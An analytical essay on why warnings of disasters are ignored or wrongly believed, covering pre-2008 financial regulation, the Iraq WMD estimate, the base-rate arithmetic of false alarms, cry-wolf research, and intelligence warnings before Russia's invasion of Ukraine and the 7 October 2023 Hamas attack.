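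Raising interest rates sharply on this evidence would have been a large gamble. It would have hurt borrowers across the country, and the Federal Reserve was already raising rates gradually. Other measures would have done little harm even if house prices had kept rising.

The clearest example is a rule that lenders must check whether borrowers can repay. The Federal Reserve issued one for high-cost mortgages in July 2008, under the same 1994 law, when subprime lending had almost ceased. The reasons for the rule were just as good in 2005. Issuing it then would have kept some people from buying homes, which mattered to politicians in both parties, but it would also have prevented many of the worst loans, which lenders made in 2006 and early 2007. A 2011 post on the blog Calculated Risk, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*, recalls regulators saying privately in 2005 that they were very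 concerned but political appointees were blocking tighter standards. This is one blogger's memory of unnamed sources, although it fits what Gramlich said about Greenspan.

The SEC could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital. By one measure, they had as little as $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in the value of those assets could wipe out their capital. Anyone could see that this was fragile without a forecast. The banks would have resisted, since more capital meant lower returns, and a regulator acting alone would have worried about driving business abroad, as Greenspan had in 1998.

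Regulators could also have asked more questions about derivatives, even after the law of 2000. In September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in 14 large dealers because they had fallen far behind in confirming their trades, and the dealers soon cleared much of the backlog. Officials with that much influence could probably also have asked who was insuring the mortgage securities, and AIG's role would have been a cause for concern.

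Even with these steps, house prices would have fallen and there would probably still have been a recession. By Meyer's test of what officials could have done at the time, the Federal Reserve was at fault for leaving mortgage lending almost unregulated in 2005, but not for failing to foresee the panic of 2008.

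## Iraq's weapons in 2002 and the arithmetic of false alarms

Before the attacks of 2001 and the crisis of 2008, officials did too little about a real danger. In 2002 the American government made the opposite mistake and believed a false warning. Its intelligence agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, and they found no stockpiles of these weapons and no nuclear program.

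People often blame ignored warnings on habits such as explaining away contrary evidence. In 2002 the people warning about Iraq's weapons had the same habits, so Iraq is useful as a control.

### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. US intelligence agencies had never devoted one to that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report. They finished the estimate within weeks. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), they judged that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, that most of its biological weapons program was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War of 1991, and that it would probably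 have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, had probably destroyed the last of its biological agents by 1992, and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program. A presidential commission told George W. Bush that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments, the Arms Control Association reported. The agencies were right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

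The WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study* (2005), attributes the 2002 overestimate of Iraq's weapons partly to earlier underestimates. In 1990 US intelligence agencies expected Iraq to need most of the decade to build a nuclear weapon, but they learned after the Gulf War that it had been much closer. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to making 30,165. Analysts who remembered this assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons again. The commission considered that a reasonable hypothesis, but found that analysts had gradually come to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons.

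### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the form needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets.

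The rocket explanation was easy to check. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in its 81-millimetre rockets, and the tubes matched those rockets' dimensions exactly. The Energy Department had circulated the rockets' dimensions in August 2001. But the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, called the rocket explanation "highly unlikely". Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

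The centrifuge explanation had serious problems. A centrifuge made from these tubes would have had only a quarter or a fifth of the capacity of Iraq's earlier prototype, so Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year. The Energy Department thought it highly unlikely that any country would choose this method. But every agency agreed the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and the CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers.

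When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts at the CIA and the army centre called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts counted contrary facts as support for it. Israeli analysts had defended the Concept in much the same way in 1973, but they were arguing that war was unlikely.

### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. That service passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency saw its role as passing on the information and did not investigate whether he was reliable.

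Several facts cast doubt on Curveball's story. The foreign intelligence service would not let American officers question him, partly because, it said, he spoke no English. An American official who did meet him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and had a bad hangover. Satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took, but CIA analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still believed much of his story.

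In the October estimate, the agencies attributed their claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, three sources had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May but had not withdrawn his report.

That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball told him that Curveball might be a fabricator too. One of the chief's subordinates argued in December that the CIA should not rely on Curveball, but the agency's weapons analysts prevailed. The division chief recalled raising the problem with the CIA's two most senior officials shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Neither official remembered him doing so. The warning was correct, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone passed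 it on to Powell, who had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech.

Curveball had claimed he was present when an accident at a mobile factory killed 12 workers in 1998. In January 2004 the CIA obtained travel records showing he was not in Iraq at the time, and it withdrew his reports that May.

### The dissents

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with the other agencies about the nuclear program. INR believed Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and might be trying to build them, but it considered the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and added that Iraq had made surprisingly little effort to keep the purchases secret.

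INR also called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". In October 2002 it warned the other agencies that documents about a uranium sale by Niger might not be authentic, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) immediately recognised the documents as forgeries.

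The estimate's readers could see these dissents. INR's view appeared at the end of the key judgments, and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. But the Energy Department's disagreement got only a parenthesis in the key judgments, and the CIA's own paper noted that "some" preferred the rocket explanation, then cited the army's experts against them. The number of agencies on the CIA's side also made its case look stronger than it was. The army centre's mistake had made the CIA more confident, and two other agencies that supported it specialised in intercepted communications and satellite images rather than centrifuges.

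The dissenters got some things wrong. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because of the reports about African uranium. One of its analysts later admitted that the department had not wanted to deny this just before a war. INR's alternative view covered only the nuclear program, so an official who trusted INR completely could still have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If investigators had found centrifuges in 2003, INR's caution might now look as misguided as Zeira's in 1973.

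The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but its mandate did not cover how policymakers used those judgments. The estimate was not the only reason for the war, since the debate about invading had begun before the agencies wrote it.

### How often a warning is true

How likely a warning is to be true depends on three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of suspected threats that are real. The hit rate, *h*, is the chance that experts will give a warning if the threat is real. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that they will give one if it is not. The probability that a given warning is true is then

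*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that *p* is 1 per cent, *h* is 90 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent. Out of 10,000 suspected threats, 100 are real, and the experts warn about 90 of them. They also warn about 990 of the 9,900 that are not real. Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings, or about 8 per cent, are true, even though the experts judge 90 per cent of the suspected threats correctly.

Catching every real threat would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 9 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. But, as Handel argued, fewer false alarms usually mean more missed threats. After 1991, analysts studying Iraq accepted weaker evidence, which made them less likely to miss a threat but more likely to raise a false alarm.

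A second warning with the same hit and false-alarm rates would raise the probability from 8 to 45 per cent if it were independent of the first. If both came from the same source, the probability would barely change. Curveball's reports were therefore much closer in value to one independent warning than to a hundred.

The formula also helps explain the mistake about the tubes. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a threat is real does not change the probability of that threat. Analysts concentrated on whether Iraq might buy such tubes if it were building centrifuges, and gave too little thought to whether it might buy them even if it were not. That was quite likely, because the tubes fitted a rocket Iraq already made.

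### When a probably false warning deserves action

An 8 per cent chance that a warning is true can still justify acting on it. Acting is worthwhile on average when that chance exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would prevent if the warning is true.

If a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 2 per cent. Officials who act on twelve warnings like those in the example will spend $240 million and, on average, prevent one $1 billion disaster and respond to eleven false alarms. Without a warning, the probability is only the base rate of 1 per cent, and the precaution is not worth its cost. The warning should therefore change the officials' decision even though it is probably wrong. The fact that a warner is usually mistaken is not enough reason to ignore the next warning.

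The same warning can justify one measure and not another. The burden of weapons inspections in Iraq was small compared with the danger, so even a modest probability that Iraq had the weapons was enough to justify them. Inspections could also improve the evidence. Before the invasion, the IAEA concluded that Iraq's aluminum tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. An invasion, which would certainly kill thousands of people, required a much higher probability, and the IAEA's findings should have lowered the estimated probability of nuclear weapons.

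This rule assumes that the precaution works and does not provoke the enemy. It also leaves out how a false alarm might affect people's response to later warnings.

### Why the numbers are hard to know

The US National Weather Service can compare thousands of tornado warnings with what happened afterwards. Nobody can do this for a novel threat.

The base rate is uncertain because an event may be absent from the historical record without being very rare. An event with a 6 per cent chance of happening each year has about a one in twenty chance of not happening in 50 years. With the hit and false-alarm rates from the example, a warning has less than a 1 per cent chance of being true if the base rate is 0.1 per cent, but a 32 per cent chance if the base rate is 5 per cent. An official who acts on warnings with at least a 2 per cent chance of being true should ignore the warning in the first case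 and act in the second, but the record may not show which case applies.

The hit rate is the share of real events that experts predicted. Estimating it requires several such events, and a novel threat has produced one at most. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires a count of the warnings that came to nothing. Few people keep that count, and it would wrongly include warnings that led people to prevent the harm. An expert's record on familiar dangers may also be a poor guide to their accuracy on a new one.

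The cost of acting is often easier to estimate. Officials can first work out how likely a threat must be to justify acting, then ask whether it could plausibly be that likely. Requiring mortgage lenders to check borrowers' incomes in 2005 would have passed this test easily.

### Do false alarms weaken later responses?

Researchers have studied the "cry wolf" effect mostly in ordinary people rather than officials. In laboratory experiments that James Bliss published in 1995, students working on another task heard alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and most responded to about the same share of them. This is a poor strategy, though it seems sensible, because people should respond to every alarm if a quarter are true and responding takes little effort.

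In a later experiment, people were less sensitive to false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

Tornadoes provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. Weather researchers call this share the false-alarm *ratio*, which differs from the false-alarm rate *f*. In the example above, the ratio is 92 per cent although *f* is 10 per cent.

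In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 onwards killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier analysis by the two economists that put the increase at 29 to 40 per cent. This is a large effect, but we can't tell from casualty figures whether people ignored the warnings.

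Trainor and colleagues therefore surveyed 804 households by telephone, within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, to ask what people had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. However, a county's actual ratio did not predict people's estimates of how common false alarms were, so it is unclear how the ratio could have influenced their behaviour. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample responded.

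Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents thought that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. The actual false alarm rate did not significantly predict whether people had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 1 per cent for each percentage point in their estimate.

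These surveys are weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than their size suggests. About 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, so there was little variation to study, and the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. Respondents also had to remember how they had reacted to past warnings. Lim and colleagues cite other studies in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, and in which missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust in the National Weather Service. Forecasters who issue fewer warnings to avoid false alarms may therefore lose trust by missing more tornadoes.

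Research on air-raid alerts in Ukraine does not rely on people's memories of how they behaved. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts from a smartphone application. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from about 17 million phones and found that people moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less as the war continued. The researchers estimated that the public's response prevented 35 to 45 per cent of casualties, and that a sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15 per cent of casualties in later periods.

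People may be right to respond less to alerts they have learned are unreliable, but the reliability of the Ukrainian alerts did not explain the decline in response. The researchers thought people were fatigued, since they responded least when the state of emergency had lasted a long time. A long series of warnings may therefore weaken the response even if the warnings are reliable.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to governments. People in a tornado's path have minutes to decide whether to take shelter, which takes fairly little effort, and they may face the same decision several times a year. Ministers receive few warnings of war, and mobilising an army can cost millions. A single false alarm can also become famous, as Elazar found after the Blue-White alert of 1973. The Iraq estimate became even more famous, and nearly twenty years later it made some European officials doubt American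 warnings about Russia.

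## Warnings of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It had seized Crimea in 2014 and backed a war in the eastern region of Donbas ever since, so Ukrainian officials knew their enemy well. But few officials in Europe had experience of a land war on the scale that followed, with missile strikes across the country and an advance on Kyiv, the capital. American and British officials had been warning of an invasion for almost four months, but most of the governments they warned did not believe them.

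Shaun Walker of the Guardian interviewed more than 100 intelligence, military, diplomatic and political insiders about those months. His account, republished in the Taipei Times as *The Phone Call* (2026), relies heavily on anonymous recollections, and officials whose services had been right had good reason to talk. The account agrees on the main sequence of events with an academic study by Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (2024).

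### What American and British services knew

The first alarm came in the spring of 2021, when Russian troops gathered near Ukraine. American intelligence suggested that President Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. President Joe Biden called him and proposed a summit. Diplomacy seemed to have worked when the speech was mild and the Russian army announced the next day that its exercises were over.

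Russia began a second build-up in September. By October the Americans had intelligence that Putin might want to take Kyiv as well as more of eastern Ukraine, and that the Russians thought they could capture the city in 72 hours. In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to describe the consequences Russia would face if it invaded. Putin would speak to him only by telephone and ignored the warning. When Burns returned, he told Biden that Putin was going to invade.

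People who had seen the evidence told Walker that much of the most important intelligence came from satellite images and intercepted messages rather than from a spy close to Putin. The images showed troops moving into position. Nobody had found a signed order to invade, and the intercepted military messages never mentioned an invasion, but some described actions that made little sense without one. Russian units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise in September stayed there with large stocks of ammunition.

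In January 2022 the Americans learned much more about Russia's plan, which was to attack from several directions, including Belarus, to land airborne troops at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, and to try to kill Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. This was close to tactical warning, but it lacked a reliable date. According to Gustafson and colleagues, officials expected an invasion on 20 January, and Biden told allies that one could come on 16 February. Russia did not invade on either day.

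### Telling allies and the public

In mid-November Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, told NATO's intelligence chiefs in Brussels that there was a real chance of a massive invasion. Richard Moore, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, supported her. Most of the others were sceptical, and some feared that a strong response would provoke Russia. Only the British and the Baltic states were fully convinced, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022).

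Biden told his staff to share as much intelligence as they could with allies and to publish some of it. Officials from several agencies checked each item for anything that might expose a source. One European official recalled receiving classified briefings and reading the same information in the New York Times a few hours later. In January the United States accused Russia of recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Britain named the man it believed Russia wanted as prime minister, a former member of parliament so marginal that many people found the claim absurd.

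One purpose of publishing intelligence was to expose Russia's pretexts for war before it could use them, a tactic known as "prebuttal". This seems to have worked fairly well, and CISAC's *Open Secrets* credits it with helping Washington rally its allies. Publication was much less effective as a warning to those allies. Gustafson and colleagues found that American assessments had no immediate effect on them. Publication also did not deter Putin. Readers of a declassified statement still had to take the evidence behind it on trust, as allied ministers did in private.

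Public warnings also hurt the country they were meant to help. Zelensky later said that Ukrainians withdrew tens of billions of dollars from their bank accounts as the media reported the danger. Governments that publish intelligence risk their reputation each time. Because their predictions about Ukraine came true, American and British intelligence services regained much of the trust they had lost over Iraq. Gustafson and colleagues worry that later releases, some based on low-confidence intelligence, could lose it again.

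### How Kyiv responded

The CIA and MI6 sent memos to Kyiv at the end of October. In mid-November Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, told Zelensky that an invasion was a matter of when rather than if. That month Zelensky sent a senior security official to a European capital with a secret message that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to pressure Russia. In January, after Burns briefed him in person, Zelensky told Ukrainians in a video to stay calm and not to stock up on food and matches.

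Valery Zaluzhny, the commander of Ukraine's armed forces, wanted martial law so that he could legally move large numbers of troops. The country's security council rejected it on 22 February and chose a weaker state of emergency. Some officers prepared anyway. Military intelligence rented safe houses in Kyiv under cover of a training exercise. On the evening before the invasion, Zaluzhny and his generals mined the sea off Odesa and moved some units, although they could have faced prosecution if Russia had not attacked.

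### Why so few governments believed the warning

Many officials had Iraq in mind. One European foreign minister reminded Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, of having believed the Americans in 2003. John Foreman, Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, thought the reluctance to trust his country was "definitely a legacy of Iraq". Some officials also recalled that in 2021 Washington had badly overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would survive. But Iraq does not explain all the doubt, because the Polish and Ukrainian officials who doubted the warning mostly gave other reasons.

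The Americans and British also hid where their most sensitive intelligence came from. The same foreign minister complained of having to take their word for it. More openness might have helped, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not think anything he had held back would have changed the sceptics' minds. Sullivan was defending his own decisions, but he was probably right about France. The French ambassador in Kyiv, Etienne de Poncins, said his side had the same information about the troops but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head".

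Most sceptics thought that a rational Putin would not attempt a full-scale invasion that was so likely to fail. Russia had far too few troops to occupy Ukraine against serious resistance. A Western intelligence service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would fight, but that was still about four million people. Polish intelligence had good information about the Russian forces in Belarus and saw new recruits short of fuel, ammunition and training. It took these forces for a diversion from a smaller attack in Donbas. Ukrainian planners also expected the main attack in Donbas, and when the war began, Russian troops outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one.

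Many outside experts reasoned in the same way. In *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, Driedger and Polianskii (2023) reviewed prominent English-language forecasts and found that most had called a full-scale invasion unlikely, largely because it would cost Russia so much. The forecasters were right about the costs but underestimated how willing Putin had become to take risks and how badly he would misjudge them. Driedger and Polianskii admit they had made the same mistake.

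Handel's paradox about reckless attacks fits this case, but the sceptics made a different mistake from the Israeli analysts of 1973, who failed to imagine Sadat's limited plan, which suited his army. In 2022 the sceptics imagined Putin's plan quite accurately. They saw that it was a bad one and concluded that he would not try it, because they assumed he knew what they knew. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of Poland's foreign intelligence agency, said his service had expected Russian intelligence to tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his army. The 10 per cent estimate was a sign that the Russians held very different beliefs.

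Zelensky had a further reason for playing down the danger. In *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*, he told Khurshudyan in August 2022 that if he had told people the previous October to save money and store food, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month and Russia would have conquered it in three days. He thought Russia wanted to weaken Ukraine through panic before attacking. If he believed the warning and kept quiet for this reason, he made an informed decision, which counts as a response by Grønning and Stenslie's standard.

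The evidence suggests that Zelensky did not fully believe the warnings. Fear of causing panic explains his public statements, but not his secret message to a European government that the scare was fake. In February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a communication in which a Chechen commander in Belarus reported that his men would soon be in Kyiv. A well-informed source told Walker that Zelensky heard the recording and remained unconvinced. Zelensky's own account is inconsistent. In the same interview, he said that "we believed there will be an invasion" and asked how anyone could have believed it.

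Zelensky was also getting contradictory advice. A senior Ukrainian official recalled that the French and Germans were telling him to ignore the warnings. His chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, spoke often to Dmitry Kozak, one of Putin's closest aides, and several Ukrainian sources thought Yermak had convinced Zelensky that a major invasion was unthinkable. Kozak probably believed this himself, because Putin had not told him the plan.

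Ukrainians still disagree about whether Zelensky's silence was a mistake. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that the interview caused a wave of public criticism from people who said they would have made different choices if they had known. Zaluzhny thinks Ukraine needed martial law by February at the latest and suffered badly without it. A general in military intelligence thinks an open warning would have made millions flee and that the country would probably have fallen. Nobody can test either claim. Zelensky could have let his officers make more of their quiet preparations, but large troop movements would have been hard to hide.

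### What the warners got wrong

The Americans and British expected Russia to win quickly. Haines thought Russia would take Kyiv in a couple of weeks, and Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled being told that the country would fall in four or five days. American officials predicted that between 3,000 and 10,000 Russian soldiers would die. By August 2023 they privately estimated that 120,000 had died.

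They had relied too much on Russia's own reports, which exaggerated the strength of its army. They may also have overcorrected for their mistake about Afghanistan, according to Gustafson and colleagues.

This mistake affected the military aid Ukraine received. Oleksiy Reznikov, who became defence minister in November 2021, saw that the Pentagon was convinced Russia would invade. He asked the Americans for more and better weapons, but they refused. Reznikov compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited military aid before the invasion and delayed advanced weapons after it.

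The warning brought Ukraine some weapons. It strengthened the case in London for sending anti-tank missiles, which proved important, and the case in Washington for sending American arms. But a government told it will be invaded and defeated within days has little reason to disrupt its economy to prepare. Zelensky told Khurshudyan that he had asked for weapons to stop the attack and had not received them, and said, "Why do I need all these warnings?"

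### Warning as persuasion

His complaint fits a theory from Meyer's research on warnings before conflicts. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning as an attempt to persuade someone. It may contain a *knowledge claim* that harm is coming, a *relevance claim* about why the harm matters to the recipient, and an *action claim* about what to do. They judge its success by whether the recipient pays more attention, changes attitude and starts to mobilise, so a warning can succeed even if the harm still occurs.

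In this theory, the source's relationship with the recipient can matter as much as the evidence. Meyer reports that the most effective warners tended to have a good record, to have earned decision-makers' personal trust, and to share their broad political outlook. They also understood what decision-makers cared about. One of the most successful warnings in the research described both the suffering a conflict would cause and how it would affect evangelical Christian voters.

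The American warning to Kyiv had a strong knowledge claim and an obvious relevance claim, but its action claim was weak because the Americans asked Zelensky to alarm his people without offering the weapons he wanted. The theory also predicts that similar evidence will persuade some recipients and not others, as happened within NATO. Britain believed the Americans, but it had seen most of their intelligence and had its own, so it is hard to tell how much of its belief came from trust rather than evidence.

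Poland fits less well because it was traditionally hawkish about Russia and should have been easy to persuade. Yet it doubted the warning despite months of American and British persuasion, and changed its mind only in the last two weeks, partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus. The same persuasion had also failed in France, where military intelligence changed its mind on the evening before the attack, also because of new intelligence.

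Germany offers a useful test because some of its warnings came from people who had no connection to Iraq or secret sources. For *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) collected 220 publications and media contributions from four German research institutes and 105 from four academics, dated from November 2021 to the eve of the invasion, and analysed the relevant ones. Michaels judged the great majority of their warnings to be timely, accurate and convincing. In mid-December, for example, one contributor warned that Russia might attack from Belarus, Crimea and Donbas at once. Many of the warnings also clearly recommended actions, such as preparing sanctions and arming Ukraine.

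The experts whom policymakers consulted told Michaels that the German government had little interest in discussing a large-scale attack. Foreign policy officials said they had thought Russia stood to lose too much to invade openly. Distrust of American intelligence was therefore only one obstacle to heeding the warnings in Berlin, and may not have been the main one.

Michaels is somewhat generous about the experts' accuracy. Many warned of a Russian attack but thought the most likely target was Donbas or a corridor to Crimea, and one who expected an attack still rated the risk of a large conventional invasion as very small. Most of the experts Michaels interviewed had thought, or hoped, until the end that a full-scale invasion would be too costly. A minister who read all the experts' work would have had good reason to prepare for war but might still have expected it in the wrong place.

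Michaels also points out that outside experts in Germany have weaker ties to policymakers than those in Britain or the United States. This supports the persuasion theory, but not strongly, because Burns and Blinken had excellent access to their German counterparts and could not convince them either. The theory includes so many factors that it can explain almost any single case afterwards. In this case, officials' beliefs about Putin seem to have mattered more than their relationship with the person warning them.

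A German official told Walker that the main lesson was to work with worst-case scenarios much more. American analysts drew a similar lesson after underestimating Iraq's weapons in 1990, and that lesson contributed to their false warning in 2002.

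## Warnings before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Islamist group that had ruled Gaza since 2007, surprised Israel with an attack on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began. Some 5,500 attackers crossed the border through 114 breaches in the fence, under cover of 3,889 rockets, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They killed more than 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages.

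Israeli intelligence had a detailed version of the plan for more than a year before the attack. Most public information about how officers handled it comes from leaks and the military's investigations of itself, and the military has not published all its findings.

### The plan called Jericho Wall

In May 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages and code-named it Jericho Wall. *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a New York Times investigation that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes the document. Under the plan, Hamas would fire rockets to drive soldiers into bunkers, use drones to disable the cameras and automated guns on the border, break through at 60 points, and overrun the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which defended the area. The plan gave no date for the attack, but Hamas followed it closely on 7 October.

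Analysts in the Gaza Division wrote that Hamas had decided to plan a raid "unprecedented in its scope". They could not tell whether Hamas's leaders had fully accepted the plan. They called it a "compass", meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but had not got there yet.

Southern Command, the headquarters above the division, had not prepared for an attack that large; its worst case was a surprise attack by several dozen fighters at six to eight points. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to a military review, reports that the Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022 and took no further measures because no new intelligence arrived. The General Staff was more worried about Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets.

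Some top commanders had never heard of the plan. Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff from January 2023, said he learned of it only after the war began. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody briefed the head of the Operations Division either. Some senior officers who did review the plan did not know that Israel had found an earlier version in 2018. This mattered because a plan that Hamas had kept and improved for four years was more worrying than a new one.

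Sources disagree on whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu knew of the Jericho Wall plan. According to Ynetnews, he learned of the 2018 version in 2018. Netanyahu has since published an account of the events before the attack. Bergman and Robovitch (2026) maintain in *The document Netanyahu published is full of lies and distortions* that the plan did reach him, contrary to his account.

### The analyst and the border soldiers

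On 6 July 2023 an analyst known as V., a non-commissioned officer in Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, emailed colleagues about a Hamas exercise. Dozens of commandos had rehearsed shooting down aircraft, capturing a kibbutz and a military training base, and killing all the cadets. They had used the same phrase from the Quran that appeared at the top of Jericho Wall. V. wrote that the exercise matched the plan and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out.

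The Gaza Division's intelligence officer praised the analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting patiently. Some of V.'s colleagues took her side, and she reminded the group of the surprise attack of 1973. In October 2026 the High Court allowed the press to name the intelligence officer as Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror. The military had by then released him from service. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* adds that V. contacted the division again in late September 2023 after noticing unusual activity. Amidror told her that a raid was unlikely and put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, by which time Hamas had attacked.

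V.'s emails in July did not predict imminent war or dispute the general belief that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, did not want war. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes a much more emphatic email from late September or early October, in which she wrote that "the hour is ripe to warn the nation". She sent it to Amidror and other senior intelligence officers, who could have passed the warning on but did not command the troops on the border.

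The border surveillance soldiers, most of them young women doing their military service, watched the fence through cameras. After the attack, some said they had seen Hamas training for an assault and reported it, but commanders ignored them. Grey Dynamics' *Aman* and Lawfare both repeat these accounts. Hamas was certainly training. Grønning and Stenslie's article for KCSI lists mock assaults on replicas of Israeli installations among the things Israeli intelligence knew about. But the evidence of what particular soldiers reported, and how officers replied, comes mostly from the soldiers' own memories, whereas journalists have seen V.'s emails and the replies.

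The same caution applies to the claim that senior officers ignored an intelligence report that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. The report's estimate was very accurate, but the claim comes from junior staff in Unit 8200 who say they were ignored when they pointed the report out.

### The last night

From the evening of 5 October, Hamas gradually activated 45 SIM cards in Gaza. According to an internal investigation by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, summarised by Michigan Public (2025), agents dismissed the SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier. At 3:03 a.m. on 7 October, the Shin Bet told the other security services and the prime minister's National Security Council that Hamas brigades were activating their phone networks, which together with other signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity". It also sent a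 team south, but the team was far too small to stop an invasion.

Military investigators counted five warning signs that night, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers explained each one away, mainly by noting that similar things had happened before. They also thought Hamas might be afraid of an Israeli attack, because a leak from a recent cabinet meeting suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders. Other signs were reassuring, such as the quiet at the border on Friday 6 October, after a summer of Friday riots that Hamas had organised at the fence.

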